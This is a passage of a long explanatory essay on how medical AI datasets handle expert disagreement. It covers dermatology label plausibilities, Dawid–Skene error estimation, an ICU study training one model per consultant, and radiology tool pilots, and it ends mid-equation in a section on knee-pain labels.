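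The top condition in this case depends on how many points each dermatologist gives in total. A dermatologist who ranks three conditions gives 1.83 points, while dermatologist 5, who named only melanoma, gives 1. If every dermatologist gave the same total, melanoma would come first, by 32% to 30%. Stutz and colleagues call the weighting arbitrary, and this case supports them.

Combining lists from several dermatologists makes the top diagnosis more reproducible. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), which introduced the dataset, a second panel of three dermatologists labelled 620 of the cases. The two panels agreed on the main diagnosis 71% of the time, compared with 58% for two individual dermatologists. A different panel would still have produced a different label in more than a quarter of the cases.

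### An expert's doubt and experts' disagreement

Dermatologist 6 was unsure and listed three possibilities, while dermatologists 2 and 5 listed no condition in common. Both the doubt and the disagreement may arise because the photograph doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, which Stutz and colleagues call inherent uncertainty. The cause may instead be annotation uncertainty, their term for uncertainty that arises because a dermatologist was careless or inexperienced, or because too few dermatologists looked at the photograph. Having more and better dermatologists label the photograph can reduce annotation uncertainty, but reducing inherent uncertainty would require examining the patient or taking a biopsy.

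Suppose 6 of 10 dermatologists choose hemangioma and 4 choose melanoma. If every possible split among dermatologists in general was equally likely beforehand, there is a 73% chance that most of them would choose hemangioma. If 60 of 100 choose it, the chance rises to 98%. The larger sample makes it nearly certain that hemangioma is the more popular answer, but still suggests that about 40% of dermatologists would choose melanoma.

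### A range of plausible labels

Stutz and colleagues assume that each case has an unknown set of percentages, one for each condition, which they call plausibilities. They use two models of how dermatologists produce lists from those percentages. One of them, the Plackett–Luce model, treats each list as a series of draws. If the percentages are 50% hemangioma, 30% melanoma and 20% skin tag, a dermatologist's first choice is hemangioma with probability 0.5. Melanoma then has 30 of the remaining 50 points, so it comes second with probability 0.6. The list "hemangioma, melanoma" has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the reverse order has probability 0.3 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.21.

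The researchers then work backwards from the lists to the percentages. They give more weight to percentages that would make the actual lists likely, and draw 1,000 sets of percentages for each case according to those weights. If the dermatologists mostly agree, the same condition comes top in nearly every draw. The case's annotation certainty is the share of draws topped by whichever condition comes top most often.

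A model normally gets a point for a case if its three best guesses include the reference label. Under the new method, it gets the share of draws in which its guesses include the top condition. Over $N$ cases,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr(\text{top condition of case } i \text{ is among the model's guesses})$$

For the lesion in the table, model A guessed atypical mole, hemangioma and ordinary mole, while model B guessed hemangioma, ordinary mole and melanoma. Both would get full marks against the single label "hemangioma". With the Plackett–Luce model, A scores 0.70 and B scores 1.00, because A left out melanoma, which often comes top. The paper's second statistical model, which draws percentages around the usual averages, gives 0.52 and 0.99. The size of A's penalty therefore depends heavily on the choice of statistical model.

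In another case, three dermatologists looked at a leg ulcer and named entirely different conditions. The first named two as equally likely, the second named two others, and the third named only cellulitis, a skin infection. The usual procedure would label the case "cellulitis" only because the third dermatologist named nothing else. One model included cellulitis in its guesses and would have scored 1, while another did not and would have scored 0. With the Plackett–Luce model, their scores were 0.58 and 0.39.

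The method also needs a number for how far to trust the dermatologists, and nobody knows the right value. Stutz and colleagues therefore report results for a range of values, which shows readers how much the results depend on this arbitrary choice. In the Plackett–Luce model, they raise the trust by counting every list up to ten times, so a case that three dermatologists looked at can be treated as if 30 had. With unlimited trust, all the draws are the same and the score is the ordinary one.

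### How far scores and rankings moved

Stutz and colleagues compared four models, chosen at random from the 30 they had trained. At a medium level of trust, the annotation certainty was well below 100% for at least a quarter of the test cases. They also tried the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, which 50 people had labelled. The certainty was below 99% for only 178 of the 10,000 test pictures in that collection.

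Models mostly scored higher against the usual single label than against the new labels. A model's accuracy could also differ by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst of the 1,000 draws. That is enough to matter when developers choose between similar models, though most draws would be closer together. For comparison, if a model's true accuracy were 75%, testing it on 1,939 cases would by itself give a margin of error of about 2 points either way. A draw that lowers one model's score may lower another's too, so the difference between two models can be more stable than either score.

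The real uncertainty could also be larger than 4 points, because the method draws percentages for each case separately and so doesn't account for habits the dermatologists share, such as rarely suspecting a certain disease.

The four models ranked differently under a stricter test, which required a model's top two or three guesses to match the top two or three conditions in each draw. Scores fell dramatically, so the models were poor at naming the less likely conditions. But this test measures a different ability as well as allowing for uncertain labels, so the change in ranking cannot be attributed to uncertainty alone.

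Even with the 419 conditions grouped into low, medium and high risk, many cases still had evidence for more than one risk level. Researchers often report accuracy on high-risk cases alone. If they selected those cases by the single label, they would leave out the lesion in the table, because its label, "hemangioma", is not high-risk. High-risk cases also had fewer readers on average, even though those readers suggested more distinct conditions.

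When two dermatologists reviewed some of the most uncertain cases, they blamed most of the disagreement on missing information or inconclusive photographs and only a little on mistakes. The review was informal, but it suggests that recruiting more readers would not settle most of these cases.

The single label also affects tools that give doctors a list of possible diagnoses. Developers can adjust the length of these lists so that they include the right answer a chosen share of the time. Stutz (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, set a target of 72% using voted labels, but the lists fell short by 10% on average when measured against the experts' own annotations.

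As with the chest X-rays, disputed cases can make a model look closer to experts than it is. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reported accuracy within three guesses, grouped by how much a panel of three dermatologists had agreed. In one collection of skin cases, dermatologists scored 92% and the AI 82% where the panel was unanimous. Where all three panel members disagreed (41% of the data), dermatologists scored 62% and the AI 63%. In the other collection, dermatologists scored higher than the AI at every level of agreement.

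The length of the lists can also distort such comparisons, since three guesses are more likely to include the right answer than one. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) deals with this by comparing each dermatologist with the other two who saw the case, and allowing the AI only as many guesses as that dermatologist made. The dermatologist made only one guess in 31% of these comparisons.

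### Estimating who is reliable

Stutz and colleagues trusted every dermatologist equally. An older family of methods estimates a separate error rate for each reader, even when nobody knows the right answers. These methods go back to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* by Dawid and Skene (1979), who were concerned with errors in patient records.

Estimating error rates seems to require the right answers, and finding the right answers seems to require the error rates. Dawid and Skene start with a guess at the answers, estimate each reader's error rates from it, use those rates to improve the guess, and repeat. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give the model in a convenient form. Each case $i$ has one true class, which is class $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. When the true class is $k$, reader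 $j$ answers $y$ with probability $\theta_{j,k,y}$. The probability of all the readings together is

$$\prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

and the method looks for the values of $\pi$ and $\theta$ that make it as large as possible.

Suppose three readers each label 100 photographs as "melanoma" or "harmless". All three agree on 58. Reader 2 disagrees with the other two on 20, reader 3 on another 20, and reader 1 on only 2. Half of the majority labels in each of these groups are "melanoma".

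The first guess uses the majority votes, which label 50 lesions as melanomas and 50 as harmless. Reader 1 matches 49 of the 50 in each class, so the first estimate of this reader's accuracy is 98%. Readers 2 and 3 each match 40 of 50, or 80%.

Now use those figures to reconsider the photograph that readers 2 and 3 called melanoma and reader 1 called harmless. If it is a melanoma, reader 1 made a rare error and the other two were right. If it is harmless, reader 1 was right and the other two both made a more common error. The two possibilities have weights of

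$$\text{melanoma: } 0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.0064$$

$$\text{harmless: } 0.5 \times 0.98 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.0196$$

The probability of melanoma is 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0196), or about 25%, so one round of estimation has overturned the majority.

| Reader 1 | Readers 2 and 3 | Majority vote | Probability of melanoma after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Both melanoma | Melanoma | 99.9% |
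| Melanoma | One melanoma, one harmless | Melanoma | 98% |
| Harmless | Both melanoma | Melanoma | 25% |

The second round raises reader 1's estimated accuracy to 98.6% and lowers the other readers' to 78.4%. With more rounds, reader 1's estimate approaches 100%, and the final labels are reader 1's answers. A sample of 100 photographs is far too small to justify that confidence. Pullin and colleagues warn that the standard algorithm often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that each reader is right 60% of the time, which the data can override.

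Dawid–Skene can work well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated readers who missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three readings per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels and majority vote recovered 79.4%. Dawid–Skene did better because it estimates separate error rates for positive and negative cases, which a vote can't do.

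### When readers share a mistake

Dawid–Skene assumes that each case has one true answer and that readers' errors are independent given that answer. It also assumes that a reader is equally likely to miss an obvious melanoma and a faint one. Like majority voting, it gives wrong answers when readers make the same mistakes, but it can also attribute errors to a reader who was right.

Suppose 50 of 100 lesions are melanomas and reader 1 labels every lesion correctly. Readers 2 and 3, who had the same teacher, miss the same 15 faint melanomas but make no other errors. The majority vote therefore finds 35 melanomas. Because readers 2 and 3 match it perfectly, the method estimates that they never err and that reader 1 raised 15 false alarms. It then gives those 15 lesions a 0% probability of melanoma. More rounds don't change these estimates, so reader 1 still has the lowest estimated accuracy.

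Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, studied this problem for AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers. In one example with three raters, a method that assumes the raters are independent assigns almost all the probability to the wrong label, even though it uses each rater's correct error rates. They also prove that adding more raters does not always help, even if each is better than chance. Their method, which also models correlations between raters' votes, did better than the older methods on three real datasets.

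Shared errors can also distort measurements of error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to estimate an upper limit on how often two AI models could agree on a false claim. Some pairs of models exceeded that limit, because the method can count agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true.

Dermatologists may share errors on some skin images. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined images that both AI models and dermatologists tend to misclassify. On these images, the dermatologists' kappa was only 0.08 with the reference label but 0.275 with one another. On a control set, the figures were 0.61 and 0.456. The two kappas are different versions of the measure, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, if the reference labels are right, a method using only the dermatologists' readings would have been very unlikely to recover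 them.

### Keeping disagreement in the dataset

Dawid–Skene produces probabilities, but it treats disagreement as error. Its label of "60% melanoma" means that melanoma has a 60% chance of being the lesion's one true diagnosis, whereas the same label in a dataset that stores vote shares means that 60% of the readers chose melanoma. If all the readers are fairly accurate and 60% of them choose melanoma, the probability of melanoma may be much higher than 60%.

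Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that researchers too often treat disagreement between labellers as noise. People may label the same item differently because it has several plausible answers or because the question is partly subjective. She calls this human label variation and wants researchers to allow for it when they collect data, train models and test them. One practical step is to publish each person's label as well as the combined one.

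Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile make a similar case in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023). They call the approach perspectivism. In its weak form, developers collect several readings of each case but may still combine them into one label. In its strong form, developers keep the separate readings throughout training and testing.

The argument for keeping disagreement in the labels is strongest when the answer depends partly on who is judging. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to people's ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. The method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence and assigned too much probability to "unsafe". People can reasonably disagree about what is offensive or dangerous, but a skin lesion either is a melanoma or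 isn't, at least if doctors agree on where melanoma begins. Dermatologists' disagreement is worth keeping because it contains evidence about how hard the case is, not because every diagnosis is equally valid.

*The problem with the 'truth'* applies this practical argument to endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Scans, surgery and tissue samples often give different results, and experts tend to speak of degrees of suspicion. If three radiologists interpret an ultrasound sign differently, the paper recommends storing the spread of their opinions as the label.

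A model can learn from such a label directly. If the label gives condition $k$ a share $\lambda_k$ and the model gives it a probability $q_k$, training usually tries to reduce

$$-\sum_k \lambda_k \ln q_k$$

For a lesion labelled 60% hemangioma and 40% melanoma, the training loss is lowest when the model also predicts 60% and 40%. If the label is simply "hemangioma", training pushes the model towards 100% hemangioma. Stutz and colleagues trained their models on the averaged percentages, as earlier teams had done. Those earlier teams reduced the percentages to one answer only when testing their models.

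### Acting on one answer

Doctors can decide whether to do a biopsy without settling on a single diagnosis. Suppose that missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. If the probability of melanoma is $p$, a biopsy is the better choice when $20p > 1 - p$, or when $p$ is above 1/21, about 5%. For the lesion in the table, the averaged lists gave melanoma a probability of 27%, well above that threshold, while the label "hemangioma" gives no reason to do a biopsy.

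This reply works only if the 27%, which is a weighted share of dermatologists' opinions, is also roughly the chance that such a lesion is a melanoma. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages might not approach the true probabilities even with an unlimited number of readers, because their model of how dermatologists make lists could be wrong. Until someone checks against biopsies or later illness how often lesions labelled 27% turn out to be melanomas, the number is better for identifying doubtful cases than for setting an exact threshold.

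### Careless errors

Another objection is that a dataset that keeps all disagreement also keeps careless errors. Suppose three dermatologists label photographs of obvious melanomas, but each independently clicks the wrong answer 10% of the time. At least one will be wrong on 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the photographs. A majority vote would correct most of these errors, since two or more dermatologists would be wrong on only 2.8% of the photographs. If the dataset stored vote shares instead, most of the affected photographs would be labelled "67% melanoma", as if they were ambiguous.

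Plank's idea covers variation that has a legitimate reason, not mistakes, but the two are hard to tell apart. Stutz and colleagues found that doing so took dermatologists considerable time even for individual cases. Their statistical models can't do it because they use only the lists and not the photographs. Three dermatologists may agree by chance on an ambiguous photograph, or disagree about a clear one because the instructions were confusing.

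Showing dermatologists the same photograph again can expose some slips, although experts also change their answers on hard cases, as they did with the knee scans. Asking for a short reason with each diagnosis would help reviewers find misclicks. Both checks take expert time, so it may make sense to reserve them for cases where the readings conflict and the possible diagnoses call for different treatment. For the lesion in the table, it matters much more whether dermatologist 5 meant to write "melanoma" than whether dermatologist 1 meant "pyogenic granuloma" or "hemangioma".

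## Intensive-care records labelled separately by each consultant

Votes, adjudication and averaged probabilities all merge the experts' readings before training. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, began by training a separate model on each expert's labels. Comparing those models shows how much a model depends on who labelled its data.

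Eleven consultants (the British term for senior, fully trained specialist doctors) at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow each graded the same 60 records, a random sample from about 80,000 hourly records of intensive-care patients. Each record consists of six numbers: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline (drugs that support blood pressure), the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, the oxygen level in the blood, the average blood pressure and the heart rate.

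The consultants rated how ill the patient was on a scale from A to E. Grade A means normal readings with little support, and E means extreme readings, probably with a lot of support. Support matters because a normal blood pressure is much less reassuring in a patient who needs large doses of drugs to maintain it.

Sleeman, Kostadinov and colleagues had collected the labels in *Resolving Differences of Opinion between Medical Experts* for an earlier study. On average, a pair of doctors gave different grades to 32 of the 60 records, and about 25 of those grades differed by only one. One doctor disagreed with each of the others on 44 to 52 records. Without that doctor, the average pair disagreed on 28.

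The 2023 paper's abstract gives a Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, of 0.383. This figure probably describes the models' answers on the 60 records, not the doctors' labels. Two doctors matched on only about 47% of records, and with five grades, chance agreement is at least 20%, so Fleiss's kappa for the labels can't be higher than

$$\frac{0.47 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} = 0.34$$

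### One model per consultant

For each consultant, the team trained a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the six numbers. The team then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there.

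The models often gave the same Swiss patient different grades. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Other training methods gave similar results.

The 60 training records, the training method and the Swiss patients were the same for every model. Only the labels changed, so apart from some randomness in how a forest is built, the models disagreed because the consultants did. For example, consultant 2 gave grade C to two of the 60 records and grade E to six, while consultant 8 gave C to 22 and E to one. Kappa between their models was 0.27.

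We can't tell from the design why the labels differed. Two consultants may have different standards, or one may have made mistakes, and a few mistakes among 60 records could noticeably change a model. No consultant graded the records twice, so we don't know how much two models would differ if they were built from the same consultant's labels on different days. Earlier work suggests that both causes matter. Rogers, Sleeman and Kinsella (2013), in *Investigating the disagreement between clinicians ratings of patients in ICUs*, fitted a statistical model to each clinician's way of rating patients. According to Sleeman and colleagues, the clinicians had distinct patterns, and each occasionally deviated from their own pattern.

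### Discharge and death

The models' predictions agreed slightly more for patients who were about to die (Fleiss's kappa 0.267) than for patients who were about to be discharged (0.174). Sylolypavan and colleagues infer that clinical experts agree more when they predict death than when they make discharge decisions.

This inference goes beyond the data, because the consultants predicted neither deaths nor discharges. They graded how ill patients were, and the two kappas compare grades that models gave to other patients. The team also warns that the consultants used grade E too rarely to support firm conclusions about deaths. The difference recurred when the models received readings from several hours, with kappas of 0.326 and 0.211 under one scoring rule and 0.579 and 0.294 under another. Doctors plausibly agree more about patients with extreme readings, but a proper test would involve asking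 them to predict who will die and who is ready to leave.

### Learnability

Sylolypavan and colleagues call a consultant's labels learnable if a model can reproduce them from the six numbers. They measured this by five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the 60 records into five groups of 12, training on four groups, predicting the consultant's grades for the fifth, and repeating this until each group has had its turn. Their score, a form of F1, is the same as accuracy here:

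$$\text{learnability} = \frac{\text{records on which the model gives the consultant's own grade}}{60}$$

The table compares learnability with performance on the Swiss patients. In the first test, the correct answer was A for a patient who was discharged alive and E for one who died. The other three grades were always wrong.

| Labels | Learnability | Discharges right (of 1,300) | Deaths right (of 1,300) | First test overall | Second test, lenient rule (of 1,064) |
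|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant 8 | 0.77 | 970 | 7 | 38% | 452 |
| Consultant 2 | 0.72 | 1,064 | 239 | 50% | 485 |
| Consultant 4 | 0.70 | 1,070 | 34 | 42% | 457 |
| Consultant 10 | 0.65 | 156 | 320 | 18% | 483 |
| Consultant 3 | 0.62 | 967 | 19 | 38% | 530 |
| Consultant 6 | 0.60 | 375 | 9 | 15% | 487 |
| Consultant 5 | 0.58 | 308 | 207 | 20% | 476 |
| Consultant 1 | 0.57 | 337 | 229 | 22% | 521 |
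| Consultant 7 | 0.55 | 900 | 0 | 35% | 485 |
| Consultant 9 | 0.52 | 556 | 354 | 35% | 542 |
| Consultant 11 | 0.50 | 329 | 213 | 21% | 551 |
| Majority of all 11 | 0.72 | | | 25% | 473 |
| Majority of the three most learnable | 0.70 | | | 44% | 480 |

The second test used readings from each patient's last five hours, because intensive-care doctors usually look at trends. The team trained a single decision tree on each set of labels, converted its grades to numbers from 1 to 5, and averaged them with more weight on the later hours. Under the lenient rule, an average of 3 or less predicted discharge, and 4 or more predicted death. The strict rule required an average of exactly 1 for discharge and more than 4 for death.

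All of these models did badly. A program that graded every patient A would have scored 50% on the first test, and only consultant 2's model beat that, by three records. The test was also unfair to the consultants. The database had no severity grades, so the team used discharge and death as stand-ins, but a patient can correctly be graded D and still die within the hour. The scores therefore measure how well severity grades predict outcomes, which the consultants had not been asked to predict.

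### The search for a best expert

If one consultant's judgement were better than everyone else's, a dataset could use only that person's labels. Sylolypavan and colleagues call such a person a "super expert". They could not check whether senior consultants gave better labels, because the data were anonymous. Instead, they reasoned that if some consultants were consistently better, the models with the highest learnability should also perform best on outside patients. In the first test, the correlation between the two was 0.51, which they considered too weak to support the idea.

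With only 11 consultants, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.85. The reasoning is also doubtful, because an outstanding doctor might follow subtle rules that no program could learn from 60 examples.

The results for individual consultants are better evidence for the cautious conclusion that there may be no super expert, because the best labels depended on the test. Consultant 2's model was clearly the best in the first test but only average in the second under the lenient rule. The best model under that rule came from consultant 11, whose labels were the least learnable, and the correlation between learnability and performance was −0.51. However, neither test was good enough to identify a super expert.

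### Does the filter work?

The paper's main recommendation is to measure learnability first and take a majority vote only among consultants whose labels pass a threshold. A threshold of about 0.7 left consultants 2, 4 and 8. In the first test, the model trained on their majority labels scored 44%, compared with 25% for the model trained on the majority of all 11. Under the strict rule in the second test, the selective majority got 374 patients right and the plain majority got 187 right.

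The case for majority voting depends on voters making independent errors about the same question, but these consultants may have been using the scale differently. If one consultant grades a stable patient A and two others grade the patient B, the majority label is B. At the other end of the scale, one E and two Ds give a D. A vote can therefore remove extreme grades, and only extreme grades earned credit in the first test. This could explain part of the plain majority's poor result.

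The filter may also have helped for a reason unrelated to label quality. The three consultants who passed it gave grade A to between 24 and 33 of the 60 records, and A was the right answer for half the patients in the first test. Under the lenient rule, which doesn't require an exact A, the selective majority got 480 patients right and the plain majority 473, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eight of the 11 individual models beat both, and two of the three "learnable" consultants had the worst models.

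Combining the three consultants added little, even where the filter seemed to work. In the first test, Consultant 2's model beat the selective majority's by 50% to 44%. When the team used decision trees on single records, both models got 287 discharges and 127 deaths right.

Learnability was not a reliable sign of good labels either. The plain majority's labels scored 0.72, as high as consultant 2's and slightly above the selective majority's, so they would also have passed the filter.

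Sixty records are also too few to rank consultants precisely. A learnability of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Consultant 4's model matched 42 of the 60 labels and consultant 10's matched 39, so which of them had a vote depended on a difference of three records. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset was small and unbalanced and call for a larger study to test their method.

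### Consistent but wrong, or inconsistent but right

Filtering by learnability may remove some noisy labellers, but it can't detect a biased one. In an interview published by the University of Chicago, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a co-author of the book *Noise*, defines bias as a systematic tendency away from the accurate value, and noise as scattered error. A consultant who graded every record C would have a learnability of 100%. A more plausible consultant, who looked only at blood pressure, would also be easy to learn, but would systematically underrate how ill patients were if their pressure was normal only because of large doses of drugs.

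The filter can also remove a doctor who uses information the model doesn't have. Suppose 100 patients have the same six numbers, but half of them have cold, mottled skin, a sign of failing circulation. A doctor who examines them correctly gives those 50 a D and the others a B. A model that receives only the six numbers must give all 100 patients the same grade, so it can match this doctor on only half of them. A second doctor never looks at the skin and gives every patient a B. The second doctor is wrong about half the patients but has a learnability of 100%, so the filter would keep the second doctor and drop the first.

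The Glasgow consultants saw only the six numbers, so none of them could have had this advantage, but they did notice what was missing. In the earlier exercise, Sleeman and colleagues asked pairs of doctors to discuss some of their disagreements through a website. One doctor had graded a record E because the patient had a fast heart rate, lowish blood pressure, and low blood oxygen despite the maximum oxygen supply. The other had graded it C, and wrote that the pressure might hint at failing circulation but that this was hard to assume without other data, such as how quickly colour returns to pressed skin. They settled on D. Doctors who label patients at the bedside have that information, and a filter based on the electronic record could penalise them for using it.

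### Later studies and alternatives to dropping experts

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with more intensive-care doctors or more records. Nomura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2024) ran the closest later test, in *Performance changes due to differences among annotating radiologists*. They used two programs, one that finds nodules in lung scans and one that finds aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. For each program, 12 radiologists labelled the same extra scans, and the team retrained a separate copy on each radiologist's labels.

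The results again depended on the labeller. Retraining the nodule program on labels from four of the radiologists, each used separately, made it worse, and three of those four were board-certified specialists rather than residents. Nomura and colleagues found no direct link between performance and years of experience. This finding is more relevant to the super-expert question than the Glasgow correlation because they knew how experienced each radiologist was. Combining several radiologists' labels seemed to help the nodule program, although the gain was not statistically significant. The aneurysm program performed worse with combined labels than with a single radiologist's labels.

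Consensus worked better in *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach*. A model trained on labels that specialists in training had agreed on scored 87.1, while the best model trained on one person's labels scored 84.8, even though the agreed set was smaller. But requiring too much agreement can make models worse. In *Toward a generalizable machine learning workflow for neurodegenerative disease staging*, researchers trained one model per annotator and used the models' votes to label new images of brain tissue. Models trained on those labels did best when a label needed two votes, and got worse as more votes were required.

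Some methods keep every expert's labels. *Learning from multiple annotators for medical image segmentation* trains one network to estimate the consensus and another to estimate each annotator's typical errors, such as drawing outlines too large. *Evaluation of a Data Annotation Platform for Large, Time-Series Datasets* (2024), another intensive-care study, suggests training a decision tree on the whole group's labels and using it to find cases where an annotator disagrees with the group, so that annotators can review them. This seems safer than excluding the annotator, since the review may show that the unusual label was right.

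Experts can also discuss their disagreements. The five pairs of Glasgow doctors started two grades apart on 11 records. After discussion, they agreed fully on seven and were within one grade on the other four. But this was an easy test, because the software had chosen pairs with few large differences and left out the outlier.

Giving experts the same cases more than once measures their consistency more directly than learnability does, and Sylolypavan and colleagues plan to do this. For *Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints*, two readers each labelled scans three times for signs of an inflammatory disease of the spine, without seeing their earlier answers. One possible training set includes only the labels that a reader gave all three times, which removes doubtful labels without excluding the reader.

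## Hospital tools, knee pain and health costs: labels checked against the goal

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied finished tools rather than experimental ones like the Glasgow models. They spent 11 months of 2019 observing the radiology department of a major US hospital, which they call Urbanside, while its managers decided whether to adopt five AI products. Most of these managers were radiologists who still read scans themselves.

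All five tools came with impressive scores, most of them AUCs. An AUC measures how well a tool separates two groups, such as patients with and without a disease. An AUC of 1 means every patient with the disease gets a higher score than every patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. The managers then tried the tools on Urbanside's patients, using labels from its own experts.

| Tool | Score its developers reported | Developers' labels | Urbanside's labels |
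|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a child's hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Outlines of brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 | Drawn by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Two senior chest radiologists |
| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | One breast radiologist |
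| Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Tissue results, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist, with tissue results or follow-up for some patients |

None of the tools met expectations. Lebovitz and colleagues report mainly the managers' reactions and give no pilot scores, so it is hard to judge how far each tool fell short. The brain tumour tool, at least, clearly failed. It included half the scalp in its outline and left out important parts of the tumour, errors that disagreement about where a tumour's edge lies could not explain.

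### The bone age tool

The bone age tool better illustrates a problem with labels. When doctors suspect that a child has a growth disorder, they match an X-ray of the child's hand to the closest picture in an atlas. This gives a bone age, which they compare with the child's real age. The tool estimated the bone age in years and months and then classified it as normal or abnormal.

At Urbanside, the tool's bone-age estimates often differed from the average of the two radiologists' estimates. One manager wondered whether the tool had learned a different standard from the one taught there. Radiologists use several atlases and methods, sometimes within one hospital, and no outside test can establish a child's true bone age. They also disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings. Another manager admitted, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are", and doubted that the department's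 opinions were a good way to test the tool.

Suppose a boy is exactly 10, and a hospital calls a bone age abnormal if it is more than two years from the real age. His bone age is 12 years and 2 months by the developers' atlas and 11 years and 9 months by the hospital's. If the tool has learned to match the developers' atlas perfectly, it labels his bone age abnormal, while the hospital labels it normal. Yet the two estimates are five months apart, within the 12-month margin the developers allowed when calculating the score of 0.989. The high score and the failed pilot could therefore both be accurate measures of the tool's agreement, each with a different set of labels.

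### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointing pilots with a distinction between know-what and know-how, which goes back to the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Michael Polanyi. Know-what is knowledge someone can write down, such as the diagnosis stored as a label. Know-how is the practical skill experts use to reach a judgement they are willing to act on. A radiologist who finds a doubtful spot on a mammogram compares it with earlier images, looks up the patient's history and may order an ultrasound. The label records only the conclusion, and sometimes the people who made the label never took these steps.

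The distinction is useful, but it covers two problems with different remedies. If labellers saw only one image, developers can get better labels by giving them the full record. But better labels will not supply information missing from the tool's own input, such as a patient's mottled skin in the case of the intensive-care model. Urbanside's managers raised this second problem with the ultrasound tool, which received two cropped images and no clinical history.

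Know-how is also a standard for the process, and a careful process can produce a wrong answer. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists sued over a missed diagnosis defend themselves by showing that they followed their profession's practices. That is a reasonable way to judge a doctor when the truth is unavailable, but checking the earlier scans doesn't help a patient whose cancer the radiologist still missed.

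The breast tools fit the explanation less well. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes a mammogram tool whose designers had radiologists label each case from a single mammogram. The 2021 paper's text describes the labels of its mammogram tool similarly, but its summary table lists biopsies performed within 120 days as the source of the labels. If the table is right, the radiologists who saw a single mammogram were probably the people the tool was compared with. Withholding the earlier images would then have made those radiologists look worse without making the labels wrong.

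In that case the pilot replaced a better label with a weaker one. A biopsy examines the tissue, while Urbanside's label for the mammogram tool was one radiologist's opinion. Whenever the tool was right and the radiologist was wrong, the pilot would have counted it as the tool's error. One manager reported many cases where the model was wrong and many where the radiologist was.

Of the five tools, the managers further explored the three whose developers had used only experts' opinions. Existing methods for bone age and brain tumours were so unreliable that the managers thought even a flawed tool might help. They were also willing to accept false alarms from the chest X-ray tool, because it only set the order in which radiologists would read the films. They wanted it to identify patients who could not wait, so they changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", even though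 it is a medical finding, so that films showing one would not be moved ahead of more urgent ones.

### Training on patients' pain

Urbanside had no better label for bone age, but researchers studying knee pain could ask the patients. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) did this in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* to investigate why Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than others.

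Osteoarthritis wears down the cartilage and bone of a joint. Radiologists usually grade it on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Black patients tend to report more pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade, so many researchers have looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress. But Kellgren and Lawrence developed the scale in the 1950s on white British patients, and it might miss damage that causes pain in other people.

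The team used data on 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Each person had X-rays at up to five visits over four years and filled in a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements. The questionnaire gives each knee a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The team trained a neural network to predict this score from the X-ray alone, using 25,049 observations from 2,877 people, and tested it on the other 1,295.

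The study changed the main label but still used radiologists' judgements in training. The team also trained the network to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded, such as bone spurs. They added these tasks to steer the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image.

To measure the racial gap, the team fitted the equation

$$\text{pain score} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{Black} + \gamma \times \text{severity}$$

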